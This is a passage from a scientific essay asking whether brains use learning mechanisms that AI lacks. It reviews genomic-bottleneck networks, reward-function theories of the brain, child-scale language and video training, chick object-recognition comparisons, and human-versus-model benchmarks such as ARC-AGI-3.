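In Zador's view, the genome holds compressed wiring rules, refined by hundreds of millions of years of selection, that let animals learn quickly by giving them a good starting point. Compression may even improve the rules, because a genome with no room for the details of particular situations has to keep what is useful across many of them.

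Kurzweil's and Zador's inferences are compatible because the inherited design could be both small and very valuable. Zador also saw no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack. If he is right, neuroscientists can look for most of the unidentified machinery in mice.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a genome that small could carry useful skills, using two artificial networks. The larger one, the p-network (for phenotype), performs a task such as recognising digits. The smaller one, the g-network (for genome), generates the p-network's weights. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules on the surfaces of real neurons. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

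The aim is to find a genome $G$ that minimises

$$J(G) = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

where $E_0(G)$ is the p-network's error before it has had any training of its own, $H(G)$ is the size of the genome, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the size of the g-network and then minimised the error. The procedure for the digits went as follows:

1. Give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
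2. Train the g-network to predict each of the p-network's weights from the labels of the two neurons it connects.
3. Use the g-network to generate a complete new set of weights, which become the p-network's starting point for the next round.
4. Repeat 500 times.

An untrained g-network produces weights so poor that a nine-layer p-network cannot learn from them, so for deeper networks the researchers phased in the g-network's weights. In round $n$, the p-network kept a share $e^{-n/20}$ of its own trained weights and took the rest from the g-network.

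The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The p-network had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A g-network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a p-network that scored 94% before any further training. Guessing would have scored 10%. At 1,038-fold compression, the generated network still scored about 79%.

Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that the compressed network would also learn related tasks faster. But when they retrained it to recognise clothing in images of the same format, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspected that recognising digits was too simple a task to teach a network anything general about images.

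The results were better on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy at the start, compared with 89% after full training. The network kept its head start but improved at the same rate as other networks. This time the compressed weights did help with a new task, reading house numbers in photographs. They helped as much as the full set of trained weights, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the uncompressed version in 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, probably because those layers had specialised in the original ten categories.

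In two video games, networks compressed about 500-fold to 800-fold started out playing almost as well as fully trained ones, and in one of the games this was true up to about 3,500-fold. Networks controlling a simulated running cheetah could be compressed much less, with good results at 4.9-fold. Ordinary training often taught the cheetah to tumble on its head or slide along on its back, which earned plenty of reward. The compressed networks learned only normal running, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. This partly supports Zador's idea that a bottleneck discards tricks that work only in one setting.

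These experiments show that a small genome can carry a skill, but they fall far short of showing that it can carry a whole brain. The human genome would have to compress the cortex by a factor of at least 100,000. Artificial networks are also unusually easy to compress. Other researchers routinely delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss, so part of the 322-fold compression may only reflect a digit network that was much bigger than it needed to be. The method does suit large brains in one respect, because a label that distinguishes $N$ neurons needs only $\log_2 N$ binary digits, so the smallest possible g-network grows very slowly with brain size. It is unknown whether a g-network that small could generate anything useful at the scale of a cortex.

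The training method is also biologically unrealistic, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. For efficiency, they trained both networks by gradient descent and let each generation inherit what the last one had learned, as in Lamarck's discredited theory of evolution.

Later versions make the genome more like a biological one. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues sort neurons into types. The genome sets only the average strength and the spread of connections between each pair of types, and the individual connections are random. This version did worse than the original at low compression but better at high compression, the condition that applies to large brains. In simulated walking and running tasks, performance fell sharply once the number of cell types fell to about 16.

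Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built a network from repeated modules and trained a small g-network to generate the links between them. With direct training, the number of trained parameters rises in proportion to the number of modules and to the square of their size. With the g-network, that number stayed almost constant as they added modules. The smaller networks also withstood random damage better. The tasks were simple tests of memory for strings of ones and zeros.

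### Evolving the ability to learn

A genome could also make an animal quick to learn without giving it any skill at birth. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated this without Lamarckian inheritance. Each network starts with inherited weights, trains by gradient descent, and is then scored. The offspring of the best networks inherit their parent's starting weights, with small random changes, but nothing the parent learned. Selection therefore favours starting weights that help a network learn.

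They tried it on a small set of facts about plants and animals, in which the input "canary can", for example, should produce "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". A network with no evolutionary history needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to learn the facts. After 4,000 generations, a network needed only 148. Before training, the evolved networks performed no better than their random ancestors. They had inherited an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some solutions over others, rather than knowledge. Shuvaev's image networks, by contrast, had started out performing better but learned no faster. A genome could therefore, in principle, supply either good performance at birth or fast learning without the other.

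The tenfold gain is less impressive because the networks evolved on the same facts that they later had to learn, whereas a child's ancestors never practised reading or algebra. With a hundred networks per generation and 100 passes each, 4,000 generations also use about 40 million passes, to save roughly 1,450 passes per network. About 28,000 descendants would have to benefit before the passes saved matched the passes used. Evolution can produce that many descendants, but an engineer can copy the trained weights into every new machine instead.

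The method failed on the other task, balancing a pole on a moving platform. The evolved networks kept the pole up for about five of a possible thousand time steps, no better than untrained networks, while ordinary gradient descent and an ordinary genetic algorithm both reached the full thousand. All the experiments ran on a laptop. The simulation also had no genomic bottleneck, because the genome was as large as the network. Midler and Pan Vazquez acknowledge that real genomes do not encode synaptic strengths, and suggest thinking of their networks as coarse wiring between whole brain modules.

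### A learner and its teacher

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the organisation Convergent Research, thinks the brain's loss and reward functions are a better place to look for the missing machinery than inherited wiring. AI researchers usually train networks on mathematically simple targets, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that evolution may have built many specific targets for different brain areas and switched them on at different stages of development, so that together they act as a curriculum.

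In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone builds on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, starts out producing little of use and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed at birth. It runs reflexes and sends the signals that guide what the learning subsystem learns. A squirrel's cortex and a human's are built largely the same way, but the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards it for handling acorns, while ours draws our attention to faces and voices.

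This division would use a small genome efficiently. A large learning network needs few instructions if it repeats one pattern, much as the code for an eight-layer artificial network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. Reward functions can be short too. Patel suggested that each might take one line of code, and that the brain might have a thousand of them. At 80 characters a line and eight bits a character, a thousand lines come to 640,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the genome.

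That figure is too low, because a line of code is short only when it can call on other code. A rule that punishes contact with spiders needs a way to detect spiders. Patel raised this problem, and Marblestone agreed that the wiring would be complicated. He expects it to take up much of the brain's share of the genome.

There is also a puzzle about how fixed circuits could respond to things that people learn. The cortex learns the concept of a spider from experience, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will end up representing it. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explains them with a fear of spiders:

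1. Something small and dark skitters towards you. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual centre in the midbrain, detects it. The steering subsystem makes you flinch and sends out a negative reward signal.
2. A group of neurons elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from many parts of the cortex. It learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex was doing just beforehand.
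3. The cortical neurons that represent spiders are often active before a flinch, so their connections to the predictor grow stronger. Connections from neurons that don't help the prediction fade.
4. Later, somebody tells you there is a spider on your back. The word activates the same cortical neurons, they activate the predictor, and you flinch at something you have not seen.

A standard rule from machine learning would be enough for the third step. Let $x_i$ be 1 when cortical neuron $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 when a flinch occurs. The predictor outputs $\hat{s} = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and then corrects itself:

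$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(s - \hat{s})\,x_i$$

Suppose that both weights start at zero, $\eta$ is 0.5, and you first meet a spider in the kitchen. The weights from the "spider" and "kitchen" neurons both rise to 0.5. The next time you enter the kitchen, nothing happens, so the kitchen weight drops to 0.25 and the spider weight stays where it was. After enough visits, only the spider predicts the flinch.

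Marblestone thinks the same process could explain why he would feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, although humans did not evolve around scientists. Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

Some findings in animals fit the theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. This looks like a set of separate teaching signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Researchers in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company.

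But these findings also fit other theories in which animals have several kinds of reward. None of the findings shows a mammal's brain tying a learned concept to an innate reaction in the way Byrnes describes. Even the location of the predictors is unsettled. Marblestone put them in the amygdala or cortex when he spoke to Patel, whereas Byrnes, according to the essay, expects to find them mainly in the extended striatum. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

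### Where the brain keeps its variety

If evolution put most of its specific instructions into the steering subsystem, that part of the brain should contain more types of cell. Researchers can now check this by measuring which genes are active in each of millions of cells, grouping cells with similar activity into types, and mapping where each type sits in the brain. By 2023 several teams had done this for the whole mouse brain and found thousands of types.

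Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review the results. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one estimate had given it as many as 1,000 types. In fact the greatest variety lies deep in the brain, in places like the hypothalamus and brainstem. Areas of the cortex contain largely the same types as one another, with modest local differences, whereas most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern as a power law. If a region has $N$ neurons and $T$ types, then

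$$T \propto N^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. A learning region grows mostly by adding copies of the same cells, and a steering region by adding new kinds.

The variety of cell types matters because it is probably how genes wire a specific circuit without learning. For one neuron to connect reliably to another, the two need molecules that recognise each other, and cells with different recognition molecules count as different types. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itching, nausea and the drive to breathe by stimulating particular groups of cells in deep brain regions.

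The atlases are good evidence that evolution built many specialised circuits outside the cortex, but weaker evidence that those circuits serve as reward functions. Swallowing, for instance, takes precisely timed movements of dozens of muscles, coordinated with breathing. A brainstem with many such routines would have many cell types even if none of them helped train the cortex. As Marblestone told Patel, nobody yet knows how most of these cells connect or what they do. Chen and Macosko's interpretation does not independently support Byrnes, since they took the idea of the two subsystems from him and thank him for his help with the paper.

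### How uniform is the cortex?

The theory also depends on the cortex being a general learner that starts with little built-in content. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, review cortical anatomy and find the same main cell types and connection patterns in areas with very different jobs and across mammalian species. They think a few wiring plans could describe most of this anatomy, for example one for connections within an area, one for signals going up the hierarchy of areas and one for signals coming back down.

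Granier and colleagues illustrate the saving with a toy cortex of 10 areas, each with 10 cell types and 100 neurons of each type. A full table of connections among these 10,000 neurons has $10^8$ entries. Listing only which types connect in which areas, with four possible kinds of connection, takes $2 \times 10^4$ bits. If every pair of areas also has to follow one of four standard plans, the total falls to 1,000 bits. The paper gives larger figures ($10^{10}$, $2 \times 10^5$ and 2,000), which do not follow from its inputs, but the saving is large either way.

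Experiments on ferrets suggest that the input to a cortical area strongly influences what it becomes. From the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then received visual signals. Many of its neurons came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and formed a similar but less orderly map. In later tests, the ferrets responded to these signals as light rather than sound.

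The rewired cortex processed vision less well than normal visual cortex does, so some of its original character survived. The operation also swapped one sense for another, so it does not show that the visual cortex could take over planning or language.

Other evidence points to more built-in structure. Gene activity in excitatory cells, which make up most of the cortex, varies considerably between cortical areas. Zador cites monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces as soon as they saw them, and rat pups whose hippocampus forms a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. Lachi and colleagues describe fish that grew up with all neural activity blocked, yet could swim and react properly to what they saw as soon as the block ended.

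Byrnes's theory can accommodate the findings on monkeys and fish. It allows for innate skills outside the cortex, and the superior colliculus may detect faces by itself. The findings on rat pups are harder to explain, since the hippocampus belongs to the learning subsystem. They suggest that evolution gave this subsystem more than a general rule and random connections, even if the particular maps come from experience.

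A uniform cortex could also contain a mechanism that AI lacks, because nobody knows what algorithm the cortex runs and an algorithm can take up very little of a genome. Granier and colleagues demonstrated how little with a simulated evolution that searched for useful ways to wire two types of cell together. It found a circuit that performs backpropagation, the method engineers use for credit assignment, and a larger network with that circuit classified a simple set of points with 96% accuracy. The researchers had made the search easier by supplying neurons and connections that could form such a circuit. Still, if a few bits of wiring can specify backpropagation, the cortex could use an equally compact learning rule that AI lacks. Marblestone's bet on reward functions partly assumes that it doesn't, but he told Patel that he does not know whether the cortex learns by something like backpropagation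 or by another method.

### What engineers would have to copy

If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, human intelligence depends on a great many evolved mechanisms that nobody has identified. That would support the first two steps of the missing-mechanism claim. It would also be a good reason to think human-like AI needs these mechanisms, at least if "human-like" includes wanting what people want, because a machine with a perfect copy of the cortex's learning rule but a squirrel's rewards would not behave like a person.

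The case is much weaker for human-level AI. An engineer who wants a machine to prove theorems can reward it for correct proofs and doesn't need to build in a fear of spiders. Marblestone notes that many AI researchers think sufficiently large language models don't need a brain's continual learning and explicit world model. Byrnes doubts that such models will reach general intelligence, and expects AI researchers to arrive at a brain-like design with its own steering subsystem.

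Even so, Byrnes argues in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is "dramatically easier" than understanding it completely. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Engineers would need the learning algorithm and a suitable set of rewards, and could leave the rest to training.

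## Children, animals and machines given comparable experience

The case for a missing mechanism depends on brains learning more than machines do from the same experience. The usual evidence is that a child learns to talk from far less language than a chatbot needs. But the child and the chatbot also take in different kinds of experience, so several groups of researchers have tried to equalise the experience and see what difference remains.

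### Words heard and words read

Children hear about 13,000 words a day, by the estimate in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). That makes 19 million words in the first four years and about 62 million by age 13. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022, read 1.4 trillion of them, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the typical diet of current models at trillions of words. To hear a single trillion, a child would need

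$$\frac{10^{12}}{13{,}000 \times 365} \approx 210{,}000\ \text{years}$$

A model trained on one trillion words has received about 16,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old, and a model trained on ten trillion has received 160,000 times as many.

Estimates of how many words children hear vary. *Evaluating Neural Language Models* gives about 10 million words a year, *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives 10 to 33 million by age three, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age. Counting tokens instead of words also makes a model's training data look larger. One collection of conversations with children, used in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), has 24 million words but about 47 million tokens. Each of these corrections changes the comparison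 by a factor of four at most, so a gap of thousands of times remains.

The ratio doesn't measure how much language a machine needs to learn what a child knows. No 13-year-old has learned law, programming and dozens of languages, as a large model does from its trillions of words. A child also hears words while looking at, handling and wanting things, whereas the model gets only text. A better test is to train a machine on as many words as a child hears and measure what it learns.

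### Training on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest held since 2023, has entrants train language models on an amount of language comparable to what a child hears. The strict track allows at most 100 million words, which is more than children hear by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The strict-small track allows 10 million. The models are tested on tasks such as picking the grammatical sentence out of a pair.

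The conditions differ somewhat from a child's. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) points out that only 39% of the text in the first round was of a kind that children plausibly encounter. Entrants may also train their models on the text up to ten times, with no limit on computing power, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation, even though the text was limited.

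By the third round, in 2025, the amount of computation predicted results less well, and the best entries came from new training objectives and new network designs. Many entrants tried a curriculum, such as giving the model easier text first, but this was less effective. The abstract of *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) exists in two versions, which differ on how much progress there was. In one, entries in the strict and interaction tracks beat the best methods of earlier years. In the other, entries in the strict-small and interaction tracks beat the organisers' baselines. The interaction results should count for less in either case, because a small model in that track learns with help from a larger one, which may have been trained on far more language than any child encounters.

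The contest has narrowed the gap but not closed it, and the organisers concluded that there was still room to innovate. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

Some studies show more precisely where models trained on little data fall short. To turn "The boy who is laughing can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's verb, here the second of two candidates, to the front: "Can the boy who is laughing swim?" A learner who had noticed only that some early verb moves to the front might produce "Is the boy who laughing can swim?" Children very rarely make that kind of error. The networks in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children, preferred questions based on word order rather than clause structure. That is slightly less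 than the low estimate of what a three-year-old has heard, so more text might have helped, but it is close enough that the failure still counts against the models.

*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. The models improved acceptably on grammar as their data grew, but they improved more slowly on word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text did. This is what one would expect if children get much of their knowledge of the world from direct experience rather than from language. Results also differed substantially depending on which child's transcripts a model was trained on. The words that a model predicted well tended to be words that children learned early, so at least part of the order in which children learn words seems to come from the language they hear.

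*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* reports the most suggestive result for the missing-mechanism claim. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter network on 18 nested sets of conversations, from half a million words up to 24 million, and tracked how well it predicted 609 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary. Children gain more from each additional stretch of experience as they accumulate it, but the networks did not. Children may be learning how to learn words, by a mechanism that this network lacks. But a child's memory and attention also mature over those years, while the network's design stays the same, and toddlers can influence what they learn next by pointing and asking for names. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

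### Through a child's eyes

Video captures some of what the transcripts leave out. SAYCam contains roughly 475 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In 2020 Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake trained networks on such video without labels. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), their work showed that high-level visual categories emerge in the networks.

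In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on language as well as video. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) reports that they paired 600,285 frames from about 200 hours of a single child's video with 37,500 things that adults said to the child at the time. The network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when a frame and an utterance had occurred together and less alike when they had not. The researchers did not supply the meaning of any word or build in the rule that words refer to objects. In the test, the network received a word and had to choose the matching picture from several. On pictures from the child's own recordings, it was about as accurate as CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

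Two hundred hours is little more than two weeks of a toddler's waking life, so in this case the machine had far less experience than the child. A generic learner can match common words to things in view without any mechanism specific to word learning. However, a two-year-old does much more than that with a word, and the test was easy because its pictures came from the same household as the network's training data.

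Later projects have used more video. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much usable data and cover all three children. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trained on 181,000 clips totaling 138 hours. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) drew on BabyView, a newer collection of about 868 hours, and showed its network roughly 1,500 hours of clips, counting repeats. Even 868 hours is only about ten weeks of waking life. If these networks still lag behind a three-year-old, the shortage of data is one obvious reason that doesn't depend on a missing mechanism.

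*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning* points out an advantage that most of the earlier networks had over children. They saw their video several times and in shuffled order, whereas a child experiences each moment once, in sequence. In 2025, Yang and Ren removed part of this advantage by training a network on a single pass through the stream, with a memory buffer much smaller than the full set of frames. Its visual learning was competitive with ordinary shuffled training. This is some evidence that learning from continuous experience does not need a mechanism beyond engineers' reach, though only for vision and only for a few hundred hours of video.

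### Chicks in a virtual box

Experimenters can control what newborn chicks experience much more tightly, because a chick can walk and look after itself on its first day, so they can decide everything it sees from the moment it hatches. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, hatched 35 chicks in darkness and kept each one alone for two weeks in a chamber with a screen on either side. During the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object and stay near it as they would near a hen. In the second week, Wood showed the object from eleven new ranges of angles, with an unfamiliar object on the opposite screen. The chicks kept choosing the object they had imprinted on, even at angles where the unfamiliar object looked more like what they had seen before.

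Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave machines the same upbringing. The procedure was:

1. Rebuild the chamber in a video game engine.
2. Move a virtual camera around in it, as a chick might move, and record 10,000 images for each of the four versions of the experiment.
3. Train networks on the images from random starting weights and without labels.
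4. Freeze each network and train a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart.
5. Test the classifier on angles it has not been trained on.

Five training methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would score 50%. A chick sees about three million images in its first week, assuming its visual system takes in about ten a second and it sleeps half the time. The largest training sets in the study had only 80,000 images, about four hours' worth.

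Pandey and colleagues also tried a network that did not use backpropagation through its layers. Each block of layers learned from its own local signal, and the network still performed as well as the chicks. For this task, it may not matter much how the brain solves credit assignment. Vision transformers, which have little built-in knowledge of how images are laid out, also did well. From an earlier version of the experiment, Pandey, Wood and Wood had concluded in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) that they are not. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) reports that untrained transformers group objects by colour, but that after training on simulated chick's-eye views of one object, they group new objects by shape. This ability did not develop when the researchers restricted where the virtual chick could look or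 move.

The weak point is the classifier, which in the main test learned from labelled pictures of both objects, taken from eleven of the twelve ranges of angles. The chicks got no labels and had not seen the second object before the test. With training pictures from only one range of angles, the classifiers did worse but still beat chance. Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels, in which a network had to reconstruct each picture. It counted as recognising the familiar object if it reconstructed that object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. The convolutional network, a standard design for images, passed, as did three of the four transformers. The networks therefore contain the information needed for recognition, but a chick also has to use that information to decide which way to walk.

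Machines that have to walk do much worse. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) put learning agents into virtual chick bodies and placed them in virtual copies of the same chambers. Among the real chicks, 87% recognised their object from new angles, compared with 5% of the 312 agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the wrong object. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. Part of the gap arises because the agents were rewarded only for novelty, while a chick wants to be near the thing it knows.

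In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) corrected this by rewarding agents according to how large the familiar object appeared in their view. All the basic agents then learned to approach it. Each chick and each agent grew up with one object turning in front of one background, and was then tested with that object in front of new backgrounds. All the chicks still recognised the object, but none of the agents did, although the researchers tried several kinds of network. The agents had learned the object and its background as a single thing because the two had always appeared together.

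This is the clearest learning gap in any of the controlled comparisons, because the experience was matched and the agents had a suitable reward. Chicks must bring something to the task that makes them treat the object as separate from the background. It may be as simple as an inherited tendency to group whatever moves together. The object moved and the background did not, and Pandey and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks learned to pick out objects only if the objects moved slowly and smoothly. Such a tendency would be an evolved mechanism that these agents lacked, but it should be within engineers' reach, since they have separated moving things from still backgrounds for decades. The agents were also small networks by the standards of 2024, and even smaller by those of 2026.

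Chicks also have limits in recognising objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. The abilities they inherit therefore do not include a general grasp of shape.

### Evolution as earlier training

Kokotajlo worries that it is unfair to compare a network that starts from random weights with a child, whose brain has evolved. The same objection applies to comparisons with chicks. On this view, the trillions of words in a chatbot's training correspond to our ancestors' experience as well as to a childhood, so part of the gap in data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, comes from leaving out that ancestral experience.

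The standard reply is that the genomic bottleneck, the limited amount of information a genome can hold, kept evolution from passing on most ancestral experience. This is right about content, since no gene stores the word "spoon" and a child has to learn every word in their own lifetime.

Even a small amount of inherited structure can help a lot. Pandey and colleagues tested their networks before any training, when only the design could help. An untrained network of 10 layers scored 60.1% and one of 34 layers scored 76.1%, though the two designs differ by only a few characters of code. Training then added 28.8 percentage points to the smaller network's score and only 4.2 to the larger one's. In these networks, good design and experience were partly interchangeable.

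The objection and the reply therefore leave the missing-mechanism claim fairly plausible as an account of how people learn, since a compact inheritance could include mechanisms that nobody has identified. The objection does more to weaken the claim that AI has to wait for those mechanisms. Because a company can copy a trained model, it can afford a very wasteful replacement for what evolution supplied. The extra data is then part of building the model, much as evolution was part of building us, and it is more useful to compare how a person and a finished model handle something new to both.

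### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) for this comparison. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on notions the designers think everyone has, such as that objects persist and things fall.

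Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level at the first encounter, so "humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that some people solved each game, not that everyone did. The score depends on the number of actions. If a good but not outstanding human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, the machine earns roughly

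$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, up to a cap, and later levels count for more. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%.

In March 2026 the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The foundation stops a run at about five times the human number of actions, so even a slow model should earn at least about 4% for each level it finishes. An average of 0.5% therefore means the models failed to finish nearly all of the levels.

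Eight months later, most of the gap had closed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to verified ARC Prize results quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A model that finished every level with the same efficiency would score 70.3% if it took about 19% more actions than the human baseline.

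The foundation had already given reasons for caution about adapted set-ups. In its early trials, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without help and 97.1% with a hand-built set of tools and strategies. On another game, it scored 0% with or without them. The people who built the tools had supplied some of the intelligence, so the standard results are better evidence of what the models themselves can learn.

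Even these could partly reflect practice. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while working on a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, used the test's numbering of colours without having been given it. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, and might have done the same with games. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which limits how much such practice would help but doesn't rule out some benefit.

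With that reservation, ARC-AGI-3 counts against the missing-mechanism claim. In March it seemed to be a clear example of something ordinary people can do at first sight and no machine can. If the obstacle had been an unidentified brain mechanism, it should have lasted at least until somebody identified the mechanism or found an equivalent, but eight months of ordinary AI development removed most of it. A defender can answer that developers did find an equivalent, but in that case it did not take them long. People still have the advantage of keeping what they learn, since a model that works out a game within one session does not necessarily keep the skill for the next.

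### Easy questions, answered every time

Current models also make mistakes that no adult would expect of something that can prove theorems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects questions that lead to such mistakes, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants. For every question, at least one model gave a wrong answer while the researchers were writing the exam.

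On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether a model gets such questions right every time. They ran each question six times. If $c$ of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

and multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. The measure is severe. One wrong answer in six on one question cuts the score for the whole family to a third. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

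The human figures don't support reading this as a shortfall against people. Individual testers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped every question that more than one of four testers missed. The best models do better than that on a single try. Nobody tested people on the repeated and varied versions. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each question right, their chance of getting all four in a family right on one attempt would be $0.908^4$, or 68%.

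People and models differ in the kinds of questions they get wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly because they misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Across the full pool of 315 candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and reasoning tasks, while the models did the reverse. Longer reasoning barely improved the models' performance on vision. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42.4 points in mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3.1 points in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses in models.

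Vision has been under selection for far longer than algebra, so it is a natural place to look for evolved mechanisms that AI lacks. These models clearly fall short of human-like vision, but the trend gives less support to the view that closing the gap requires a discovery about the brain. On the consistency measure for vision, OpenAI's score rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's rose from 30.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% with Claude Fable 5.2.

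## Laboratory experiments on how brains learn

Behavioural tests can show that chicks separate an object from its background and that simulated agents do not, but to find out how the chicks do it, neuroscientists have to look inside a brain, preferably while it is learning. They have made the most progress on learning from reward, where they have an equation and know which cells seem to compute it. They know much less about what determines which synapses in the cortex change, and they disagree about how much a single neuron computes.

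### Learning from reward

An animal that finds food at the end of a maze has to work out which of its earlier turns helped. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s, partly from data on animals, solves this problem by comparing each prediction with the next one. Let $V_t$ be the learner's prediction, at time $t$, of all the reward still to come. The TD error is

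$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives at that moment, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things are going better than predicted. The learner corrects the earlier prediction by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, so it can learn from a wrong turn before it reaches the dead end.

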